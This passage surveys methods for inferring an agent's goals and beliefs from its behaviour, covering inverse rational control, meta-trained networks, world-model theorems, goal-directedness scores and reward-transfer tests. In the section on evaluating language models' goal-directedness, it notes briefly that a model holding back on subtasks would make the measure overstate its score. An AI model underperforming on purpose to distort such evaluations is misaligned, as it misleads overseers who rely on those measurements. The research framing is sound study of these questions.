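The usual framework for these cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities T(s′|s, a) of an ordinary Markov decision process, plus a set of observations and the probability O(o|s) of each observation in each state. The agent receives the observation o but not the state s.

What it can have is a belief state b(s), the probability of each state given everything it has observed and done so far. After an action a and a new observation o, the belief becomes

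$$b'(s') = \frac{1}{Z}\, O(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The belief contains everything in the history that matters for the next choice. One can therefore treat the belief itself as the state and solve the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process.

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal that forages at two boxes. At each time step, food appears in the first box with probability 0.15 if the box is empty, and disappears with probability 0.05 if it is full. A colour on the box gives an ambiguous hint. The simulation had five colours, but two are enough here. Suppose the box shows red with probability 0.6 when it contains food and 0.4 when it doesn't. The animal has just emptied the box, so its belief that there is food is 0. One step later, before it looks at the colour, the belief is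 0.15. If the colour is red, the belief rises to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.15}{0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.85} \approx 0.21$$

and a second red in the next step raises it to 0.41.

Wu and colleagues gave their animal wrong assumptions about how often food appeared and disappeared, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. Its assumptions about the colours were also slightly wrong. If it took the probability of red to be 0.66 with food and 0.42 without, its belief that food was present would be 0.28 after one red and 0.51 after two.

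Now suppose that food is worth 1 and that the animal presses the button to open the box whenever its belief exceeds the cost of pressing. If it presses after a single red, the cost must be below 0.21 under the correct assumptions, or below 0.28 under the mistaken ones. A cost of 0.25 is therefore possible only if the animal holds the mistaken assumptions. More generally, the expected reward of an action is the sum of b(s)R(s, a) over the states, so a single choice depends only on the products of beliefs and rewards. An animal that thinks food half as likely but values it twice as much would make the same choice.

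Watching the animal after many different histories can separate its beliefs from its costs, because the beliefs have to change with the evidence while the costs stay the same. The table gives the belief that the box contains food at various times after the animal emptied it, when there are no colour cues.

| Steps since the box was emptied | Correct assumptions | Mistaken assumptions |
|---|---|---|
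| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The mistaken animal is too optimistic at first and too pessimistic later. A lower penalty for pressing the button couldn't produce this reversal, because it would make an animal more willing to press after any delay.

### Fitting goals and beliefs together

The method that Wu and colleagues call inverse rational control assumes that an agent takes the best actions for its own goals, given its own model of the world. Since the model may be wrong, such an agent can be rational without being optimal. The method has three steps:

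1. Define a family of agents that face the same kind of task. The parameters θ specify each agent's rewards and costs, and its assumptions about how the world changes and how reliable its observations are. The experimenter knows the true parameters of the world, which may differ from the agent's assumptions.
2. Work out the best policy for every θ.
3. Find the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable.

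Wu and colleagues carried out the second step by dividing the range of beliefs into bins and solving the resulting decision process. This becomes impractical when positions, movements and beliefs all vary continuously. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, instead trained one policy for the whole family. One neural network chooses actions and another estimates how good those actions are. Both receive θ as an extra input, and each training episode uses a newly drawn θ. After training, the policy π(a|b; θ) approximates the best behaviour of any agent in the family, so the search for θ doesn't require training a new agent for each guess.

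The search still has to deal with beliefs that nobody can observe. In the foraging task, the experimenter at least sees the same colours as the animal. Kwon and colleagues also allowed for noise inside the animal's nervous system, which makes the observations private as well. Their algorithm starts from a guess at θ and draws 50 sequences of observations and beliefs that could have accompanied the recorded actions. It then adjusts θ to increase

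$$\sum_{l}\sum_{t}\Big[\ln O\big(o_t^{(l)} \mid s_t; \theta\big) + \ln \pi\big(a_t \mid b_t^{(l)}; \theta\big)\Big]$$

where l numbers the sequences and t the time steps. The part with O favours sensory assumptions that make the imagined observations likely, given where the agent really was. The part with π favours parameters that make the actions sensible, given what the agent would have believed. The algorithm then draws new sequences and repeats the process.

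### From simulated foragers to monkeys

In the test by Wu and colleagues, pressing the button reduced the simulated animal's reward by 0.3, each move between locations reduced it by 0.2, and resting in the middle added 0.2 per step. The researchers tried to recover these values and the animal's mistaken assumptions from 5,000 time steps of behaviour. The estimates were close, but their errors had opposing effects on how often the animal pressed the button. The inferred animal expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the original did, which by itself would have made it press more, but the inferred penalty for pressing was too high, which made it press less.

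These errors nearly cancelled out. When the researchers simulated a second animal with the inferred parameters, it chose each action about as often as the original, spent similar amounts of time in each place, and waited about as long between presses. Wu and colleagues rightly conclude that the inferred model is consistent with the behaviour, but the match also shows that two animals with somewhat different beliefs and costs can be hard to tell apart by such statistics. They expect more data to reduce the discrepancy.

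*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) extends the group's foraging work. It again reports recovering the internal model and reward function of simulated agents that performed suboptimally, and it also analyses simulated neural activity. In a talk abstract, Pitkow describes the simulated brain as an artificial neural network trained on a foraging task. The researchers inferred the network's beliefs from its behaviour and then looked for matching patterns in its activity.

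Kwon and colleagues tested their version on a task called "catching fireflies", which neuroscientists also give to animals in virtual reality. A target appears briefly somewhere on the ground. The agent steers towards the remembered spot and earns a reward if it stops close enough. There are no landmarks, so the agent has to estimate its position from the apparent motion of the ground. Its belief consists of an estimated position and the uncertainty of that estimate.

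From 500 attempts, each with about 5 to 15 time points, Kwon and colleagues recovered parameters that closely matched the true ones. They examined the effect of the amount of data for two parameters, the gains that determine how far a given control movement takes the agent. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of attempts, so four times as much data halved it. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, complained that it gave too few details of the simulated agent for anyone to replicate the experiment from the text.

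As in Chalk and colleagues' simulations, the agents in these tests belonged to the family that the researchers searched. A real animal might not, for example if it wrongly believes that food in one box makes food in the other more likely. If every agent in the family treats the boxes as independent, this belief could show up as a strange cost of travelling. Wu and colleagues suggest including such false beliefs in the family, but the analyst can include only the ones they think of.

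*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) reports the first use of inverse rational control on experimental data. The monkeys steered with a joystick, and the inferred quantities included their uncertainty about their position, the sensory noise they assumed, and how they weighed rewards against the effort of acting. By 2024, researchers had also fitted the choices of a monkey foraging at three food boxes. They used a simulator of the world the monkey assumes instead of deriving belief updates by hand.

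*Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* applies a similar idea to people who follow a moving target with a computer mouse. Someone who lags behind the target may see it poorly or may be reluctant to make large movements. The method estimates perceptual uncertainty and this reluctance together, along with the variability of the person's actions and any mistaken assumptions about how the target moves. The true parameters of real subjects are unknown, so these applications are harder to judge than the simulations.

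### Recurrent networks that match a known optimum

Inverse rational control assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Nobody programs an ordinary recurrent network to do this, but some kinds of training encourage it. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) studied networks that faced a new task in every training episode and had to learn it from experience within that episode. The weights stay fixed during an episode, so only the network's internal state can store what it learns.

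One task is to predict the tosses of a coin whose bias changes from episode to episode. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the best forecast after h heads and t tails is

$$p(\text{heads}) = \frac{h + 1}{h + t + 2}$$

so after heads, tails, heads it is 3/5. An optimal predictor needs to remember only the two counts. There were ten prediction tasks and four in which the network chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. In all 14, the researchers could calculate the Bayes-optimal behaviour, meaning the best possible behaviour on average over the tasks in the training distribution.

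Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks per task and compared them with Bayes-optimal agents over 500 episodes of 20 steps. For prediction tasks, they measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, summed over the episode. For slot-machine tasks, they compared earnings, because different policies can be equally good. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents. Training runs differed early on but converged to the same behaviour.

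The researchers also asked whether the networks' internal states were organised like those of the optimal agent. They borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. Let $g_N(x, s)$ be the next state of machine N after input x in state s, and let $f_N(x, s)$ be its output. Machine M simulates N if some translation m from N's states to M's states satisfies

$$m\big(g_N(x,s)\big) = g_M\big(x, m(s)\big), \qquad f_N(x,s) = f_M\big(x, m(s)\big)$$

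for every state and input that can occur. In other words, one can translate N's state and then let M process the input, or let N process the input and then translate, and the result is the same. Since no exact translation was likely to exist, the researchers trained a small neural network to find an approximate one, and measured the remaining errors in states and outputs.

Translating from the trained network to the optimal agent worked well, but the reverse translation sometimes gave noticeably different outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the trained networks store more information than the task requires. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the optimal agent in the same state, because both contain two heads and one tail, but they may put the network in two different states, and no translation can map the agent's one state to both. They also found that even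 untrained networks often had states that translated well, probably because a large random network ends up in a different state for every input history. Similar states are therefore poor evidence of similar computation unless the outputs also match.

Mikulik and colleagues chose both the training objective and the range of tasks, so they knew the optimum before they looked at the networks. Their result confirms a function they already had good reason to attribute to the networks, but it doesn't test whether an analyst could have discovered that function. The agreement is still informative, because training could have produced a cruder rule, such as giving too much weight to the latest toss. The researchers caution that in more complex tasks, the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may not reach it.

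In the coin task, the network's training score was best when its forecast equalled the true probability given the evidence, so an analyst who knows this can take each forecast as a belief. A network that forecasts heads with probability 2/3 after a single head acts as if all biases were equally likely, whereas a forecast of 0.6 suggests that it expects most coins to be closer to fair. The choice of a slot machine is harder to interpret because it also depends on what the agent values and how far it looks ahead.

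If the match with Bayesian updating holds more widely, a network's mistaken beliefs should often reflect its training. A forager trained where food appears with probability 0.2 would presumably still expect that rate where the true rate was 0.15. Studies of the internal activity of trained networks give this some support. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* reports belief-like dynamics in that activity, and *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* uses errors in decoded location beliefs to explain why some networks cope badly with changed controls.

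### Recovering a model of the world from a policy

Inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from a policy and a model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, solved the complementary problem of working out a model of the world from a policy and its goals. Their theorem requires the following:

- The environment has a finite number of states, every state is reachable from every other, there are at least two actions, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the state fully.
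- The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every goal up to this depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its maximum failure rate relative to an optimal agent.

The policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

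$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 when n = 51 and 0.03 when n = 501. Even an agent that often fails gives an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences. Rare events are the exception, because for P = 0.01 and n = 51 the error can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about them.

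The proof infers probabilities from an agent's choices between two options. For example, food might appear in a glass-lidded box with probability 0.15 each time the agent waits beside it while it is empty. The agent meets its goal if it first turns left and food then appears more than k times in 100 such waits, or if it first turns right and food appears at most k times. A well-informed agent turns left for every k up to 14 and right from 15 onwards. An analyst who knows nothing about the box can vary k, see the agent switch at 15, and estimate the probability as 15/100.

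Richens and colleagues proved that when an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, even perfect performance does not guarantee any useful limit on the transition probabilities. This is because the agent can choose the more promising of two actions without knowing how likely either is to succeed.

In an experiment, the researchers generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on varying amounts of experience from it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's condition. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the maximum goal depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 4%. The condition therefore seems stricter than necessary, at least in a small environment.

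The theorem concerns the environment's real dynamics because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. It doesn't assume that the agent has beliefs or uses a model to plan. Suppose an agent with the glass-lidded box turns left up to k = 19 and right from k = 20. The procedure returns a probability of 0.2, although the true value is 0.15. At k = 19, the agent picks an option that succeeds only about one time in ten. It may believe that food appears with probability 0.2, but it might also have the right probability and plan badly, or just have a habit of turning left.

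To interpret 0.2 as the agent's belief, the analyst must assume instead that the agent performs nearly optimally according to its own model. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure then recovers that model, with the same limit on the error. Inverse rational control relies on a similar assumption, but here the analyst knows the agent's goals. This assumption presupposes that the agent has a model, whereas the original theorem proves that a competent agent's policy contains one.

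Richens and colleagues also leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables if it could not see the full state. Their theorem therefore doesn't yet apply to the forager with opaque boxes, or to most situations where a network needs its memory.

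## Measuring whether the network pursues a goal at all

Inverse methods return an objective for almost any behaviour. They found a reward function that perfectly fitted even the network that simulated the weather. An analyst therefore needs to ask how much better a goal predicts the behaviour than a description without one. MacDermott and colleagues measure this with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares the goal's predictions with those of random choice.

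### Scoring a mouse

A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor. There is cheese at the left or right end with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. The candidate utility U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Calculating MEG takes three steps:

1. Model an agent that pursues U at every level of competence. For each average utility that is achievable, take the policy that achieves it with the highest entropy. This policy is as random as that level of success allows, so it assumes as little as possible about the agent.
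2. Find which of these policies best predicts the observed behaviour, as measured by the average log probability it gives to the actions taken.
3. Subtract the score of a prediction that gives every action the same probability.

In a Markov decision process, the policies in the first step are the soft-optimal ones, one for each value of β. They have no habit term, unlike those of Chalk and colleagues. With k actions at each step t,

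$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log\frac{1}{k}\Big)\Big]$$

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. A soft-optimal mouse does so with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + e^{-\beta})$, which equals 0.8 when β = log 2. The average log probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing would give log ½ = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is perfectly predictable from its goal, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

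Predictable behaviour is not enough for a high score. A mouse that always turns left finds the cheese half the time, but its score for cheese is zero because no soft-optimal policy for finding cheese predicts its moves better than chance.

MEG can be read as the average evidence that a system is pursuing the goal rather than choosing at random. Ten runs of the 80% mouse provide about 1.9 nats of evidence on average, which favours the cheese hypothesis by a factor of about 7. Longer tasks and larger sets of actions allow higher scores, so raw scores from different tasks are not directly comparable.

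Searching over β also makes the scale of the utility irrelevant. If β were fixed at 1, the average log probability of the perfect mouse's moves would be −0.13 under U and −0.018 under 2U. The mouse would seem more goal-directed just because the analyst had doubled the utility.

### Known and unknown utilities

When the candidate utility is known, the only thing to search for is β. The algorithm starts with a guess, works out the soft-optimal policy, and compares the average utility of the real policy with that of the model. The difference between them is the slope of the predictive score:

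$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[U]$$

The procedure raises β when the real agent's average utility is higher than the model's, and lowers β when it is lower. The 80% mouse has an average utility of 0.6, while the model's is only 0.46 at a first guess of β = 0.5, so β rises. The procedure finds the best β because the score has a single peak. For a perfectly optimal agent, β grows without limit, but the score still converges.

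When the utility is unknown, the analyst chooses a family of utility functions, such as a small neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and searches it for the function with the highest score. Each round adjusts β as before and also adjusts θ to give more utility to states that the real agent visits more often than the model does. (The published pseudocode adds the change in θ to β instead, apparently a misprint.) The search can stop at a local maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

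The analyst can also name only the variables that the goal might concern. If the mouse's goal concerns only whether it gets the cheese, and since the scale doesn't matter, there are three cases: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or is indifferent.

Suppose an agent can affect a target only through certain intermediate variables. MacDermott and colleagues proved that the agent's score for those variables, under the best utility for them, is at least as high as its score for the target. An agent with plans for next week must therefore also appear goal-directed about the state of the world tomorrow. This spares the analyst from looking far ahead, but the analyst also can't tell from a high score whether the agent is pursuing something as an end or as a means to something else.

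### Why easier goals score lower

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping onto the cliff, which runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of carrying the agent an extra square up. The reward is +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

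One experiment widened the goal from one square to four and measured the optimal policy for each version. The table shows each policy's score for the reward it was optimal for and for the best utility the search found.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

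More policies do well when the goal is wider, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The scores for the true reward fall as the goal widens, apart from a small rise at the end. The scores in the last column stay high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does. In the first row, however, the search found a lower score than the true reward gives, although a utility close to the true reward should have been available to it, so the lower bound can fall short even in a tiny world.

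The other experiment mixed random moves into the policy. With 10% random moves, the score was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility found. With 50%, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9. The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 seems out of proportion to 10% random moves. A likely reason is that soft-optimal agents rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas the random moves were as common beside the cliff as anywhere else. A low score can therefore mean that the model of errors is wrong rather than that the goal is weak.

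### What can make the score misleading

Every deterministic policy gets the maximum MEG score when the target variables are its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. For example, the mouse that always turns left scores 0.69 for "having turned left". MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. The analyst can leave actions out of the target variables, but this doesn't always help. The mouse's next position shows which way it turned, so a utility function that rewards being on the left also gives 0.69.

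McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system in a broad class with inputs and outputs can be interpreted, at least trivially, as the best way to achieve some goal given some beliefs. A goal and beliefs can uniquely specify such a system if and only if it is deterministic.

MEG also gives the same score to a policy that minimises a utility as to one that maximises it, because β can be negative. For example, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 on the cheese utility. This is the same ambiguity as between rational and anti-rational planners. MacDermott and colleagues defend the unsigned score as a measure of how unlikely the performance is to be accidental, but suggest that anyone who disagrees can make the score negative when the policy does worse than random.

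The score also depends on which variables the analyst records. If the mouse is looking for warmth and the analyst records only cheese, the score will be misleadingly low. Recording a variable in finer detail can change the score too. The score also depends on the situations the agent visits. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend their time in different parts of the grid and receive very different scores. A utility that predicts well in the situations the agent visited may fail after the environment changes.

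Finally, the calculation requires the ability to run alternative policies in the environment, so a recording of behaviour alone isn't enough.

### Agent or device

Random choice is a weak rival. A machine that runs in circles is far from random, but people rarely feel the need to give it a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared goals with simple mechanical rules instead. They call a system a device if the best description is a rule linking inputs to outputs, and an agent if the best description is something it optimises. Starting with equal odds, they used Bayes' rule:

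$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agents under consideration, and $M_d$ is the same average for devices.

The test system was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal was one of the four balloons, and it took the best action except for an unknown proportion of errors. A device looked up its move in a table with 24 entries, according to its last move and what was in front of it. There are about 10¹⁴ such tables if each entry is a single move.

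Under the device hypothesis, the table is learned from the data. When a situation first arises, each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4. If the same situation arises again, the move seen before has a probability of 2/5, which rises further each time that move is repeated. Repetitive behaviour therefore favours a device, while a direct route through varied surroundings favours an agent, because a single goal explains every move.

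The table gives the negative log probability of each path under the two hypotheses, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
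| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path favours an agent by about 900 to 1. The slow path also favours an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

The result for the path towards two balloons depends heavily on the hypotheses. The figure of 30.3 comes from a model in which agents sometimes change their goal. If they can't, the figure rises to 92.1 and the triangle looks like a device. A system with a goal that the analyst hasn't thought of could be misclassified in the same way. The random path has a 92% probability of being a device, but both hypotheses explain it worse than guessing uniformly among four moves, which would give 138.6.

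Orseau and colleagues also considered letting a device follow any rule that a computer program could express, with shorter programs given more weight. But a device could then contain a planner, so describing an agent as a device would add at most the planner's length to the description, however complicated the agent's behaviour. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. A thermostat remains a borderline case, since "heat when it's cold" is about as short as "keep the room near 20 °C". For a go-playing network, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

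### Separating effort from ability

A system can fail to reach a goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able to. MEG doesn't separate these explanations. Arghal and colleagues raise the same concern about behavioural measures in general, and added probes of the model's internal activity to their grid-world study. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, kept to behaviour but adjusted for ability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal, and measure it as

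$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

where R is the return on a task, π is the model's actual policy, and "able" stands for a policy that makes full use of the model's capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than random.

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing from three, four or five blocks that were 5 to 10 cm tall. The model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could measure a single block when that was its whole task. They then simulated 10,000 towers that it could have built with that accuracy. The score is the model's actual improvement over random towers divided by the simulated improvement. If random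 towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 16.8 cm and the model's real ones 16.35 cm, the score is 1.35/1.8 = 0.75.

The other tasks were to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, to build those towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all now several generations old. Most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on.

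The scores differed from task performance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes in building the equal towers, but did about as well on the whole task as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to order, but did no better than the others on the whole task, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The length of the conversation didn't fully explain the shortfall, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one long conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it.

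The forum post *GDM paper* gives scores above 95% for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 and above 70% for GPT-4. It concludes that the test is mostly saturated, so it couldn't show whether later models are more goal-directed. Harder tasks could fix this, as long as researchers can still split them into parts and test each part separately.

A more serious weakness is that the measure assumes models use their full abilities on the short subtasks. A model that also held back on these would appear less able than it is, and its score would be too high. The measure also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly might measure each block only once because it is pursuing that competing goal, not because it has no goal.

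### Finding the agent in the first place

All these measures assume that somebody has already identified the system and its actions. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, tried to avoid this assumption. They trained one agent to collect food in a 15 by 15 grid and used its networks as a template for what an agent is like. A second system started from this template and observed another grid, where an agent was heading for the lower-left edge and a decoy was wandering at random. The system learned to predict changes in the grid as if something there were perceiving, choosing and valuing outcomes much as the template did. Training penalised departures from the template's weights.

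The researchers then had the system play the edge game itself, using the values it had inferred. After 35 episodes it did far better than a random walker and approached the score of the agent it had watched. This suggests that it had learned from the agent and not from the decoy, although it never explicitly labelled either one. However, a random decoy is easy to reject. A decoy that ran in circles, like Orseau and colleagues' triangle, would better test whether the method detects goals or just regular movement.

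### Whether there is anything to measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of its variations on the mouse example, there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, and a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one that isn't. MEG gives both a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score in this case, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. This objection counts against MacDermott and colleagues' claim that a system can never be goal-directed towards a utility it cannot affect, but not against their more careful statement that MEG measures evidence, and that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

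In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the MEG score depends on how one formalises the mouse's influence on the outcome. But if every policy has the same expected utility, the only policy in MEG's first step is the random one, so the score is zero by definition. The score can be non-zero only if the utility also depends on something the mouse can affect, such as how long it survives.

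Their objection about the level of detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Further experiments could rule out some of these goals, but there are always finer distinctions to draw. A result from CliffWorld supports their objection: the policy that was optimal for a four-square goal scored 18.9 for that goal and 35.4 for the best utility found, which was a narrower goal than the one the researchers had set.

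They also describe two mice, each trying to reach the cheese first. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends in turn on what the other expects of it. Such games quickly become impractical to solve as the number of options grows. If an analyst instead treats the second mouse as a fixed part of the environment, the prediction might fail as soon as that mouse adapts.

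Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that to decide whether a system is an agent, an observer has to choose where the system ends, which variables count as causes, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Their example is a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 °C, which an observer could describe as having the goal of doing so.

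MacDermott and colleagues appear not to have published a reply to Rajcic and Søgaard. *The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to the general worry that goals are only an interpretation. It points out that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit, because the analyst has to state the candidate objectives. This defence is reasonable, since two analysts who agree on the variables, the utilities and the environment should get the same score, just as people who agree on a frame of reference can measure speed. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. The remaining disagreement is about what a high score establishes. *The Veto Variable* concedes that a high score shows only that the behaviour comes close to maximising some function, not that this function is the agent's own.

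## Testing an inferred objective by prediction in new conditions

Several rewards can fit the same recording, but they often imply different responses when the network's conditions change. Chalk and colleagues hypothesise that a circuit's function stays fixed while its responses adapt. If so, a reward inferred in one condition should predict the responses in another. Checking this prediction is the main test available for a real recording, because nobody knows the true reward.

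### The procedure

1. Record the network in one condition and infer a reward.
2. Change the condition, and keep the inferred reward as it is.
3. Calculate the best responses for that reward in the new condition.
4. Give the network time to adapt, record it again, and measure how far the predicted responses are from the recorded ones.
5. Measure how far the old responses are from the new ones.

The last step gives the baseline of assuming no change. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure, the reward has helped only if

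$$D_{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{predicted}}) < D_{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{old}})$$

Without this comparison, a useless reward could appear to predict well just because the network hardly changed. A stricter baseline would apply the old response probabilities in the new condition, since activity can change even if no unit has adapted. For instance, if one input becomes rarer, so does the activity it causes.

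The third step requires deciding what "the same constraints" means. The analyst can hold fixed either λ, the penalty per unit of information, or the amount of information the units use. Chalk and colleagues did the latter, adjusting λ by hand to keep the average coding cost constant. Had they left λ at 0.114 after removing one of eight units, nλ would have fallen from 0.91 to 0.80. A unit that fires half the time overall, and for which firing has an advantage of 1, would then fire with probability 0.78 instead of 0.75. Nobody knows which of these stays constant in a real circuit, so the analyst should choose before looking at the new data.

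*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a formal version of this standard. It calls an inferred reward "disentangled" if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered. A single recording rarely guarantees this. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of behavioural models, a reward learned under one set of dynamics may have the wrong optimal policies under another. The proof relies on the ambiguity in the slippery-grid example, which doesn't arise for Chalk and colleagues' rewards. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which observing a single expert in one environment is enough to infer a reward that transfers under small changes in the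 dynamics. Predictions are therefore safest when the changes are small, but the no-change baseline is also hardest to beat there.

### Rarer inputs and missing units

In their first test, Chalk and colleagues changed the input to the eight-unit network so that it switched from −1 to +1 with probability 0.01 and back with probability 0.03. The input was therefore +1 a quarter of the time instead of half.

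The reward for each state stays the same, but the best responses change. Suppose the network should fire two spikes for −1 and six for +1. If it does, each unit fires 3/8 of the time on average instead of half. The habit term in the soft-optimal policy then makes every unit less likely to fire for a given advantage. With nλ still at 0.91, a unit for which firing has an advantage of 1 would fire with probability 0.64 instead of 0.75.

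In the second test, the researchers removed one of the eight units. The remaining seven still had to produce two or six spikes, so when six were required, each had to fire about 86% of the time instead of 75%. In both tests, the predicted responses came closer to the optimal ones as the original recording got longer. The researchers also plotted the no-change baseline, which shows how much data is needed before inferring a reward gives better predictions than assuming no change.

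The stricter baseline matters most when a unit is missing. Each unit responds to how many of the others are firing, so losing one can make the rest fire more even if their response probabilities stay the same. Some of the recovery would then come from ordinary feedback.

The prediction from the efficient-coding network was more surprising. All seven units had originally responded in the same way, but when the network was re-optimised for rarer lit pixels, it had two types of unit with different response curves and average firing rates. The original responses don't suggest two types, so finding them in a real circuit would be stronger evidence for the inferred objective than finding a small shift in firing rates.

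### The ring of twelve units

The ring network had a reward in only 12 of its 4,096 states, those with exactly four adjacent units active. Chalk and colleagues inferred three rewards for it: a sparse one (only a few states matter), a pairwise one (pairs of units matter) and a global one (only the number of active units matters). The sparse and pairwise rewards predicted how the network would respond when the coding cost, λ, was doubled to 0.1, but the global reward did not. In the re-optimised network, the positive couplings between neighbours grew stronger, and the hill of activity sometimes jumped from one place to another instead of drifting.

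There are 495 ways to choose four units out of twelve, and the global reward is the same for all of them. In the original recording the active units were usually neighbours, so their number predicted the reward well. But when the network is re-optimised for the number alone, nothing in the objective favours neighbours. This would also be true at the old coding cost, so re-optimising under the original conditions, which takes little effort and no new recording, would presumably have exposed the problem too.

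Chalk and colleagues also used the inferred reward to predict the effects of two other interventions. Removing the connections between units three or more places apart produced two uncoordinated peaks of activity, and forcing two units to stay active kept the hill of activity in one place. These simulations used λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1 respectively, so they differed from the original network in λ as well as in the intervention.

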